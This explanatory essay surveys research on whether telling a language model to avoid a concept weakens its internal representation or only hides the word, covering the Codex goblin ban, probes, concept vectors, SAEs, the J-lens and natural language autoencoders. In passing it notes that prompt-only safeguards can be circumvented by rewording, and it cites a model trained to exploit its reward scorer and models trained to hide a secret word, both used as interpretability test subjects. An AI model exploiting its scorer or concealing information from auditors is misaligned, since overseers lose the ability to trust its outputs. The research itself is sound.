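# Does telling a language model to avoid a concept change its internal representations or only its outputs?

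## What does it mean to suppress a concept in a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by repeatedly computing which word or word fragment is likely to come next and adding one. People who deploy these models often write prohibitions into the prompt, such as "do not mention knives" or "avoid politics". When the model complies, its answer leaves out the forbidden subject. Prompt-level suppression means getting this result using only an instruction in the prompt, without altering the model.

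The absence of a word from a model's answer reveals little about the computation that produced the answer. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) ask whether telling a model to avoid a concept reduces its internal representation of that concept or only keeps the concept out of the text. They say this matters in practice because, if the concept stays active inside the model, a small change of wording may be enough to bring it back into the text. That would help explain why users can so often get around safeguards that consist only of instructions.

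### The goblin instruction

OpenAI's published instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent, forbid the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they are unmistakably relevant to the user's request. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the line on 28 April, and Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* pointed out that it appears twice in the prompt.

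OpenAI published an explanation a day later, *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1, its models had used creatures in metaphors more and more often, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". This training used reinforcement learning, which scores outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score meant to encourage nerdiness favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt, probably helped by later training on text the models had written.

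OpenAI removed the reward that caused the problem and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so for that model it used a sentence in the prompt instead. Changing rewards and data alters what a model learns, while adding a sentence to the prompt leaves the trained model unchanged. OpenAI also published a command that removes every line containing "goblins" from the instructions, for users who want the model to mention creatures again.

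So the disposition to talk about goblins was still there in GPT-5.5. The sentence may also have changed how the model processed goblins, or it may only have kept the word out of its outputs, and outputs are a poor guide to which. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports small tests, ten samples each, of several GPT models with and without the Codex prompt. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned goblins in single-turn chat under either condition, so the habit evidently depends on context. But when asked whether goblins are good or bad, it answered "bad" ten times out of ten without the Codex prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with it. The goblin line is a tiny part of a long prompt, so we can't attribute the reversal to that line. The reversal does show that a prompt containing a ban on goblins can coincide with a changed response to them, which counting forbidden words would not detect.

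### What a prompt can and cannot change

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then processes them in successive steps called layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, has 28 layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

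Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions into the current one, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a given position therefore depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. In the prompt "Describe a kitchen. Do not mention knives.", the vectors at "Describe a kitchen" cannot reflect the prohibition, because it comes later. The vector at "knives" starts out encoding the word the user wants to avoid. The vectors at the answer's tokens can draw on the whole prompt, though they may use very little of it. A concept may therefore be strong at one position and faint at another within a single response, so a claim that it "is active" means little unless it specifies the position.

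All these vectors are activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a particular text. The weights are the numbers that training has set, about seven billion of them in the Qwen model, and they stay the same whatever the user types. This distinction also separates the main ways of suppressing a concept:

- Prompting changes the input. The activations change as a consequence, and the effect lasts only as long as the instruction stays in the text that the model is processing.
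- Activation steering changes the activations directly while the model runs, for instance by adding or subtracting a direction associated with the concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it to inject concepts into Claude models and then asked the models whether they noticed anything.
- Fine-tuning changes the weights, by continuing the training on chosen examples or rewards.
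- Unlearning changes the weights too, with the narrower aim of making the model lose chosen knowledge while it keeps the rest.

The methods that change weights can be used for the same purpose. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) presents supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate target answers), reinforcement learning and an unlearning method as alternative ways to suppress the same unwanted behaviour.

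### Forbidding a word and forbidding its meaning

A writer can bring a knife to mind without using the word, by writing "blade" or "what you chop onions with", or by describing a cutting board with a half-sliced onion on it. A concept cluster is a concept together with its names, synonyms and close associates, such as knife, blade, cutting and chopping. Ramnauth and Scassellati based their experiments on a similar idea. For the concept "white bear", their library includes other names such as "polar bear", indirect descriptions such as "predator associated with sea ice", and settings where the animal would naturally appear, such as a request to describe an arctic environment.

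Some prohibitions apply only to words. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, quotes Mistral Vibe's prompt, which bans filler words including "robust" and "seamless", and OpenCode's, which bans openers such as "Got it". A model obeys the first ban if it writes "sturdy" where it would have written "robust". In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gives a clearer example, a request to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris". "The city on the Seine" is an acceptable answer, but a model can hardly arrive at it without representing Paris in some way, so suppressing the word's meaning would make the task harder.

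Other prohibitions apply to a concept, whatever words express it. In one of Ramnauth and Scassellati's conditions, the prompt forbids the model to "mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The instruction doesn't contain the word "bear", but an answer that mentioned a polar bear would violate it.

The Codex line restricts both words and a concept. It lists six words and then extends the ban to a whole category, presumably so that the model would not switch from goblins to another creature, such as an owl. It also makes an exception for relevant cases, such as a user debugging a game full of goblins, so the model must still recognise the concept to apply the rule. The word "goblin" can also appear without its usual meaning. GPT-5.5 seemed to Gizmodo's reporter to be using it much like "thingy", without referring to a creature, while OpenAI searched the training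 data and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A concept's associates are the hard part of the cluster to judge. Ramnauth and Scassellati imagine a model that describes a kitchen without knives and fills it with cutting boards and chopping. These could be traces of the suppressed knife, but kitchens contain cutting boards, so they would also appear in many descriptions by a model that had received no instruction about knives. Only a comparison with such descriptions can separate the two explanations.

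### Why the question needs sharpening

An instruction to avoid a concept does change a model's internal representations in the literal sense, but so does almost any change to the prompt, even an added comma. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give a standard transformer different vectors at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), that function is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random choice of weights hits with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by giving weights for which the distance is above zero, then show that ordinary gradient descent does not push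 a model into the measure-zero set. Exceptions can be engineered, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, but they found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models.

The same result means that we also can't test for suppression by checking whether the forbidden concept is still recoverable. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the activations at all positions of a layer. Given the activations for "do not mention knives", it would return the whole prompt, including the word "knives". In principle, even the vector at the last position is enough to identify the prompt. The word would be recoverable even if the model made no use of the idea of a knife.

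The theorem gives no size for the difference between two prompts and does not tie it to any concept. It leaves open whether the representation of the concept itself gets weaker, at which layers and token positions, and compared with what. The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Lindsey had Claude Opus 4.1 write an unrelated sentence with an instruction either to think about aquariums or not to think about them, then measured how closely the activations at the tokens of that sentence aligned with a vector for the word. The alignment was weaker under "don't think about" than under "think about" but still above the baseline, so the prohibition suppressed the concept by the first comparison and raised it by the second.

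### The possible answers

A model told to avoid a concept might keep it as active as if the prompt had simply mentioned it, and block only the output. Some of Rana's results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fit this possibility. Rana gave the model 2,500 prompts, each with one natural single-word answer, and forbade that word. Rana then used the logit lens, which reads off the next-word probabilities the model would give if it stopped at a given layer. The forbidden word's probability was near zero up to layer 21 with or without the ban, and the instruction made a visible difference only in layers 22 to 27. In cases where the model had complied, replacing the activations in layers 20 to 27 with those from a run without the ban raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38. The same replacement in early layers had no effect. These results are good evidence that the model blocks the *word* in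 late layers, but much weaker evidence about what happens to the meaning, since a model can represent the French capital for many layers before "Paris" becomes a likely next token, and the logit lens would not detect it in those layers.

Or the instruction may weaken the concept without eliminating it. Lindsey's aquarium results fit this answer, as do Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiments on three open models. In those experiments, the concept was generally easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, somewhat harder when the prompt forbade it, and much harder when it was absent. Weakening can range from slight to severe, so a concept at nine tenths of its usual strength and one at a tenth would both count.

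A stronger claim is that the concept falls to the level it would have had if nobody had mentioned it. Only this would justify saying that a prompt had removed the concept from the computation, and even then only at the layers and positions measured, since the weights would still contain everything the model had learned about it. *Verbalizable Representations* reports a direct test in which Claude models copied an unrelated sentence. With no instruction about the target concept, it almost never appeared in the readout. Prompts that described the concept as irrelevant kept it well below its level after a bare mention, though above zero, while prompts of the form "do not think about X" left it at about the same level as a bare mention. Whether a prompt suppresses a concept in this sense may therefore depend on how the prohibition is phrased.

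The remaining possibility is that the model keeps the concept in another form, as something to avoid. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) starts from the premise that a model must activate some representation of X to follow the instruction "do not mention X". Psychologists have proposed something similar about people who try not to think of a white bear: they keep checking for the thought, which keeps bringing it to mind. *Verbalizable Representations* offers some causal support. After part of the representation of an implied country was removed in the earlier targeted layers, Claude could still name the country on request but failed far more often when asked to name a different one.

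The analogy with human thought suppression also suggests that forbidding a concept could make it *more* active than mentioning it does. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for this and found no consistent effect, only isolated ones in particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention.

These answers can all be true at once. A model might weaken a concept at most positions, keep some trace of it as something to avoid, and still block the word in the last few layers. The answers are also easy to confuse. If a model represents "knife" differently when told to avoid it than when the prompt merely mentions it, a detector built from ordinary mentions could miss the concept and make it seem to be gone.

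## How can one tell whether a suppressed concept is still represented?

To look for a concept like "knife" in an activation, a researcher needs a procedure that turns thousands of unlabeled numbers into something readable, such as a score or a few words. Most of the evidence on prompt-level suppression comes from five procedures: linear probes, concept vectors, SAE latents, the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders. They respond to different parts of the activation, so one procedure can still detect a suppressed concept when another no longer does.

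### Probes and concept vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect one concept. The researcher collects texts that evoke the concept and similar texts that do not, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation h at a chosen layer. Training then finds a weight for each number in h, and the finished probe computes

f(h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The dot product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. The logistic function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that h resembles the activations from texts about the concept.

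Ramnauth and Scassellati trained a probe for each concept at every layer and tested the probes on prompts not used in training. They measure suppression as the probe's score under the prohibition minus its score on a matched prompt without the concept. A probe for "white bear" could do well just by detecting snow, so they added near misses to the negative examples, such as "A large animal moved through the snow." The boundary of a concept is still a judgement call. In their library, "predator associated with sea ice" is a description of a white bear, but a sentence about an arctic predator near the shoreline is a negative example.

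A probe detects only what it learned from its training texts, and a linear probe misses anything the model stores in a nonlinear form. A probe's score is also a poor measure of how strongly a prompt evokes the concept. Because σ flattens near 1, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 takes as large a change in w · h as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67. Two prompts with nearly equal high scores may therefore evoke the concept to quite different degrees.

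A concept vector needs no trained classifier. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a forum post that tests 25 open models, follows Lindsey's recipe. Its authors run the model on "Tell me about bread", take the residual stream at the prompt's last token, and subtract the average of the same reading for 99 unrelated words. The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common and leaves a direction v that is specific to bread. Cosine similarity then measures how closely another activation h points in that direction:

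cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

The bars stand for the length of a vector. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and a negative value means the angle between them is larger than a right angle. The post uses the raw projection, which is the cosine multiplied by |h|, so a longer activation gives a larger reading.

How v is built also limits what it can detect. A model that has just read "Tell me about bread" is about to explain bread, and its state may differ from that of a model that represents bread but is not about to discuss it. The vector may also point partly towards related concepts such as flour and baking, so a high reading could come from those instead of bread.

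### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and activations with three dimensions instead of thousands. The concept vector for bread is v = (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. A model copies the sentence "The bus was crowded" after three different prompts, and a researcher records the activation at the same word each time.

| Prompt | Activation h | h · v | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Think about bread" | (12, 4, 3) | 24 | 24/65 = 0.37 |
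| "Don't think about bread" | (12, −3, 4) | 7 | 7/65 = 0.11 |
| No mention of bread | (12, 4, −3) | 0 | 0/65 = 0.00 |

All three activations have length 13, so the divisor in each cosine is 13 × 5 = 65. Subtracting the no-mention cosine from the other two gives paired differences of 0.37 for "think" and 0.11 for "don't think". The representation of bread under "don't think" is therefore much weaker than under "think", but slightly stronger than when bread isn't mentioned.

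Pairing helps because sentences differ in how close they already are to the concept. Suppose the model also copies "She packed a picnic basket", with cosines of 0.57, 0.33 and 0.21. The paired differences are 0.36 and 0.12, almost the same as for the bus sentence. But the picnic sentence with no mention of bread has a higher cosine (0.21) than the bus sentence with "don't think about bread" (0.11). In a plot of the raw cosines, the variation between sentences could easily hide the effect of the instruction.

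In some models, a few dimensions are also hundreds of times larger than the rest, regardless of the text. If the example had a fourth dimension, equal to 1,000 in every activation and 0 in v, the dot products would stay the same, but the length of each activation would rise from 13 to about 1,000, and the cosines would shrink to 0.005, 0.001 and 0. The model would represent bread exactly as before, but all three prompts would seem to give the same result.

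Mean-centring corrects this. The researcher averages the activations over many prompts that never name the concept, then subtracts that average from every activation before computing the cosine. If the prompts did name the concept, the subtraction would remove part of the effect too. If the average is 1,000 in the fourth dimension and 0 in the others, subtracting it restores the original 0.37, 0.11 and 0. Real data rarely give such exact results. Cosines computed with centring are not comparable with cosines computed without it.

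The raw projection avoids the shrinkage because it doesn't divide by |h|. In the example it is 4.8, 1.4 and 0, with or without the fourth dimension. This holds only if v is exactly 0 in that dimension. If v were 0.1 there, a 5% fluctuation in the large value would move the projection by about 1.0, which is most of the "don't think" effect.

### Splitting an activation into features

With a probe or a concept vector, the researcher has to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an autoencoder as a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted internal code. In the sparse kind, training penalises the network for using many units of the code at once. The result is an approximation of the form

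h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a fixed direction and nearly all the coefficients a are zero for any given activation. Each unit is an SAE latent, and its coefficient is how strongly it fires. To study suppression, a researcher picks the latents that fire on "bread" but not on unrelated words, then checks whether they fire while the model obeys "don't think about bread".

The latents have no names, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and guess what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld point out that training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a direction may not be meaningful, and that a label can fit the examples while describing something that only correlates with the real feature.

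The SAE may also have no latent for the concept. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined a Claude model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system scoring its answers. Using an SAE trained on general text, AI agents investigating the model found features for individual symptoms, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting the scorer. Finding no active latent is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, because the penalty on active units favours dropping faint components, and a suppressed concept may well be faint.

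### Turning activations into words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the effect that an activation has on the model's later output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds it in three steps:

1. Take the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and work out how a tiny change to it would alter the final-layer vectors at that position and every later one. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian matrix.
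2. Average the matrices over positions and over a thousand varied prompts. This gives one matrix for each layer, J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where E means the average and t′ is any position from t onwards.
3. Multiply h by J_ℓ, normalise the result, and apply the unembedding matrix W_U: lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)). The softmax turns the token scores into proportions that add up to 1.

The top words in the resulting list might be "orange", "lemon" and "fruit". Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens, which Rana used. The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from its use in one particular prompt.

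A researcher could instead fit a regression that predicts the final layer from an earlier one. Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), explains why this works less well. When basketball is represented in an early layer, related ideas tend to appear in the final layer. A regression captures that correlation, so its output includes associations the model has yet to compute. The Jacobian stays closer to what the activation already contains, because a tiny change to h is too small to trigger that further processing. This helps in studying suppression, because a readout that itself added "cutting board" would be useless for distinguishing the concept of a knife from related concepts.

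Each token has its own J-lens vector, and the J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by adding a small number of these vectors, usually at most 25. Anthropic's researchers split concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. They then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped its choice for another in the activations. When they swapped only the J-space parts of the two concept vectors, the new choice was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. The rate was 88% when they swapped pure J-lens vectors and 5% when they swapped the remainders, scaled up to the same size as the J-space parts. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

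A cosine with the whole concept vector therefore mostly reflects components that have little to do with what the model can report. A probe's reading can change without a matching change in the J-lens readout, and vice versa. In the same study, sentences in the past tense raised the reading of a tense probe by six standard deviations, even with the J-space part removed, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. Telling Claude to imagine that some JavaScript was Python moved "python" up the list but barely changed the reading of a probe for Python code. So if an instruction pushes "bread" out of the J-lens readout, most of the bread vector could still be there.

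The J-lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. Its output is a list of words without grammar, so "bread" looks the same whether the model is planning to mention bread or to avoid it. Nanda, who reproduced the main findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, expects the method to miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

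A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the model under study and adapt them. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Joint training reduces the average squared error

L = E |h − AR(z)|²

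where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E|h − h̄|², with h̄ the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The Claude versions reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula does not require the description to be true or even readable. Training keeps it readable by starting from summaries that Claude wrote and penalising drift from that style. Descriptions can still include false details. For example, a description of a text about Korean history named a chronicle that was not in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims are more reliable when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's processing, such as a claim that it is avoiding bread.

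Šekrst and Geld object that good reconstruction shows only that a description *identifies* an activation, as a nickname can pick out a person without describing them. That seems right, so whether the verbalizer mentions a suppressed concept doesn't establish whether the activation represents it. The verbalizer might infer "avoiding bread" from other cues, or omit bread because the reconstructor doesn't need it. Making NLAs more truthful may also make them less likely to detect a concept. When Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded a verbalizer for true claims and penalised false ones, its accuracy improved substantially, but it became less sensitive to concepts that they had injected into the activations.

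### Where in the text to look

When a model is told not to mention knives, the interesting question is whether attention carries the concept forward to the answer's tokens. Finding the concept at the word "knives" in the instruction shows only that the model processed that word.

Averaging readings over a whole text blurs this distinction because the average may include the instruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati compared readings at the last token, at concept-related tokens, and averaged over all tokens, and found effects of different sizes at different layers. Their indirect prohibition omits the forbidden word, but the problem remains because a phrase about a large white arctic mammal evokes the animal by itself.

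A cleaner method, used in *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, is to have the model copy a fixed sentence and measure its activations only on the copied tokens. The copied words are identical under every prompt, so any difference in activations must come from the instruction. In free writing, a model told to avoid the topic of knives also writes different sentences, which change the activations too.

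How easily a suppressed concept can be recovered also depends on the position within the answer and the layer being read. Bazzani and Mossing ran an NLA on models trained to keep a secret word. The NLA recovered the word far more often at the start of the answer than anywhere else, and averaging over more positions made it steadily harder to recover. By contrast, signs that a model had made up a fact were present throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the window grew wider than the passage. Some secret words, including "snow" and "moon", were easier to recover from early layers than from layer 24, the layer on which they had trained the NLA.

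Reporting only the highest reading keeps averaging from diluting the signal, but searching more positions and layers makes a chance hit more likely. *Verbalizable Representations* counts a success if the target ranks first in the J-lens list for at least one position and layer. This is fair as long as the baseline is scored over the same number of positions and layers.

### What to compare it with

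Ramnauth and Scassellati pair each task, such as "Describe an arctic environment", with several additions. The task with nothing added is a no-mention baseline, which shows how much the task evokes the concept by itself.

A mention baseline names the concept but gives no instruction about it, which separates the effect of the prohibition from the effect of reading the word. *Verbalizable Representations* uses this kind of baseline. What Ramnauth and Scassellati call a mention is the prompt "Include white bear in the description", which asks the model to write about the animal. A concept that is weaker under "do not mention" than under "include" may still be as strong as after a bare mention, so their comparison cannot show that the prohibition itself weakened the representation.

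Another control is to tell the model not to mention an unrelated concept. If "do not mention flowers" changes the white-bear reading as much as "do not mention white bear" does, the change comes from being given a prohibition of any kind.

### Three meanings of "white bear effect"

The white bear comes from an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues, published in 1987 as *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*. Participants spoke their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear. They rang a bell whenever one came to mind, which happened repeatedly. When the experimenters then told them to think of a white bear, they did so more often than people who had been free to think of it from the start.

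Writers on language models use the analogy for three different claims:

- **Persistence**: a prohibition leaves the concept more active than if nobody had mentioned it.
- **Amplification**: a prohibition makes the concept more active than a bare mention does.
- **Rebound**: after the prohibition ends, the concept comes back more strongly than it would have without a period of suppression.

Persistence is the easiest of the three to show, because any trace left by reading the word counts, so evidence for it is not evidence for amplification or rebound. *Verbalizable Representations* uses the analogy in this sense in its main text, and in an appendix applies it to a prohibition that leaves the concept at about the same level as a bare mention. Ramnauth and Scassellati reserve the strong form of the effect for amplification. They write it as f(suppressed) > f(mentioned), and their "include"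 prompt serves as the mention. Rebound is the later surge in thoughts of white bears that Wegner found, and testing for it requires a second stage in which the prohibition no longer applies.

### Present, used, or stored as something to avoid

All these readings show that a concept is decodable, meaning that an outside observer can recover it from the activations. Testing whether the model also uses the concept requires an intervention. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature for Texas appeared to become active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing the concept changed the answer in the predicted way, which shows that the model was using the concept to produce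 its answer.

Interventions can mislead too. Removing one direction may leave the same information in others, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model was not using the concept. The answer may also change only because the intervention damaged the computation, so careful researchers also make an equally large change to an unrelated concept for comparison. Ramnauth and Scassellati made no such interventions, and they acknowledge that the concepts they detected might help the model comply or might merely be present while it complies.

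A commenter on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* suggested that a model might represent bread as something to avoid, AVOID(bread), in a very different direction from its ordinary representation of bread as a subject, TOPIC(bread). Probes, the J-lens and NLAs could then all give low readings even though the information was still present in another format.

The researchers agreed that this was possible. They replied that a model representing its instructions internally seemed "within the spirit" of what they wanted to measure, and that separating the cases would take finer-grained tasks or "some algebra of thoughts". The commenter answered that the results might then show only that different prompts induce different representations, which is a weaker claim than that models control their activations. The researchers did not see a clear difference between the two claims.

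Their reply is a reasonable defence of the benchmark, which tests whether instructions can change a reading, but it doesn't justify inferring from a low reading that the concept has gone. Researchers could train a probe on the copied sentences alone to tell "don't think about bread" from "don't think about cheese". If the probe succeeded, it would show that the activations on those tokens still carry information about which concept was forbidden, even where the ordinary bread vector detects nothing. Any two prompts almost always leave some difference in the activations, so the result would be convincing only if the probe also worked on new sentences and new wordings. Even then, only an intervention could show whether the model relies on that information to avoid bread.

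## Can the forbidden concept be decoded from the model's activations?

Ramnauth and Scassellati provide the most direct evidence that a forbidden concept can be decoded from a model's activations. They applied linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and got much higher scores when a prompt prohibited a concept than when the prompt left it out. They seem to have probed the tokens of the prohibition itself, which affects what the scores can show about suppression.

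### The probing experiments

The experiments cover 17 concepts, among them knives, passwords, self-harm and the white bear. There are 136 tasks, an average of eight per concept, and each task comes in five versions. For the white bear, one task is "Describe an arctic environment", followed by one of these:

- nothing (the no-mention baseline)
- "Include white bear in the description"
- "Do not mention white bear" (direct prohibition)
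- an instruction not to mention or allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" (indirect prohibition)
- "Do not mention flowers" (unrelated prohibition)

Ramnauth and Scassellati trained the probes on 65% of their example texts and tested them on the rest, repeating this with three random splits. The average AUC on the test texts was between 0.86 and 0.92. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random text about the concept higher than a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers then applied the probes to the prompts above, leaving out any run in which the model named the concept despite the prohibition.

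The table gives mean scores for the last token, the average over all tokens, and the average over tokens associated with the concept, each at the layer where the direct prohibition raised the score most.

| Tokens read | Layer | No mention | "Include" | Direct prohibition | Indirect prohibition | Rise under direct prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.366 | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.278 |
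| All tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.761 | 0.792 | 0.664 | 0.632 |
| Concept tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.556 | 0.810 |

These rises are unlikely to be due to chance, since even the smallest has a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.34. The indirect prohibition also raised the score with all three methods, by up to 0.529 at layer 32, the last layer.

Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the test on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT to see whether other models behave the same way, using only the indirect prohibition and averaging over all tokens. The largest rise was 0.526 in Mistral, 0.481 in Gemma, and 0.511 in Llama. In all three models, the rise was smaller in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. It peaked at layer 0 in Mistral, layer 28 (the last) in Gemma, and layer 1 in Llama, although the other analysis had put Llama's indirect peak at layer 32. These locations vary so widely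 that no single one should be given much weight.

### What the ordering supports

Ramnauth and Scassellati report an overall ranking with "include" highest, prohibition second, and no mention far below both. This ranking supports persistence and counts against amplification. The experiments don't test rebound, because the prohibition never ends.

The direct prohibition scores above "include" in every row of the table. The gap is large at the last token, 0.667 against 0.366, and "include" scores slightly below the no-mention baseline there. The wording of the prompts offers a simpler explanation than amplification. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the forbidden words, whereas "Include white bear in the description" ends with other words. In an early layer, a vector at the end of the prompt is likely to reflect the words just before it.

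The concept tokens allow a fairer comparison, because both prompts contain them. On these tokens, the two scores are identical at layer 0 and almost identical at layer 4. The "include" score is then higher by about 0.07 from layer 8 to layer 16, and by about 0.02 in the last layers. The prohibition seems to weaken the concept slightly at the words that name it, although scores this close to 1 can hide larger changes in the activations.

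Averaged over layers, "include" scored 0.55 in Mistral, the indirect prohibition 0.46 and no mention 0.09. Gemma and Llama gave the same order, but they support the ranking less well than they appear to, because "include" names the concept and the indirect prohibition only describes it. The missing name, rather than the prohibition, could explain the gap between their scores.

### Did the probes just read the prompt?

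The forbidden concept must be decodable from the model's activations at the concept tokens. The researchers excluded runs in which the model named the concept, so under a direct prohibition the only tokens that name it are in the instruction.

At layer 0, the "include" and "do not mention" prompts both score 0.802, while the no-mention baseline scores 0.219. The tables list 33 readings for Llama's 32 layers, so layer 0 must be the vectors that enter the first layer, before attention has brought in anything from other positions. The vector for "bear" is therefore the same in both prompts, which is why their scores match. The rise of 0.583 over the baseline is nearly three quarters of the peak of 0.810, and it is present before the model has processed the sentence.

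The average over all tokens almost certainly includes the prompt too. Ramnauth and Scassellati average over "non-padding" positions, meaning every token except the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. They chose averaging partly to reduce bias from "instruction endings", which suggests that their last token is the end of the instruction. Their formulas refer to steps in generating the answer, but their tables give results only by layer, with no separate scores for the answer's tokens.

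So the peaks in layers 1 to 4 may largely reflect the model reading the forbidden word. Reading the word can't be the only cause, because the indirect prohibition raises the score without using "bear". But the description it uses instead also evokes the animal. Separating the effect of the description from that of the prohibition would require a prompt with the same description that forbids nothing, and none of the five versions is like that.

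Mistral's peak at layer 0 raises a further doubt, because the probe may be responding to words that often accompany the concept rather than to the concept itself. At layer 0, the model has not yet combined "large", "white" and "mammal" into the idea of a bear, so the averaged vectors represent only separate words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which traces probe scores back to the internal features that produce them, found something similar for other concepts. Two first-layer features carried most of the signal in a probe for toxicity. In a probe for sentiment, the most informative feature fired almost equally on positive and negative texts, so it probably detected the type of prompt rather than the sentiment.

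Ramnauth and Scassellati report attention and output results for the unrelated prohibition, but no probe scores, so we can't tell whether it would also raise the score.

The last-token results in deeper layers are more informative about suppression because the model prepares to answer at the end of the prompt, and by the deeper layers it could combine the instruction with the task. There, the rise under both kinds of prohibition shrank, while the concept remained easy to detect under "include". This fits the model reading the forbidden concept and then carrying less of it forward, though part of the contrast must arise because the "include" instruction requires the model to write about the concept.

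### How models represent "not"

If the probes mostly detect a model reading "do not mention white bear", it helps to know how models represent negated phrases. However, Ramnauth and Scassellati distinguish negation from prohibition: "not dangerous" changes what a sentence claims, while "do not mention danger" is an instruction to leave danger out. Findings about one may not fully apply to the other.

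Older models often ignored negation. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) asked BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, to complete "Birds can" and "Birds cannot". Its top answer to both was "fly". In *What BERT is not* (2019), BERT never preferred the true completion of simple negated sentences such as "A robin is not a". It did much better on sentences that people might write, such as one saying that quitting smoking isn't easy, probably because similar sentences were common in its training data. These results helped motivate the idea that a prohibited concept stays active, but they cover only the models' predictions, not their activations.

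Newer models still make such mistakes, even though they register the negation internally. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model preferred the right answer in only 50.5% of cases, against 95.2% without the negation. But adding "not" shifted its preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time. Attention in later layers pushed the model back towards words associated with amphibians, such as "frog". When the researchers blocked that attention, accuracy rose to 67.8%.

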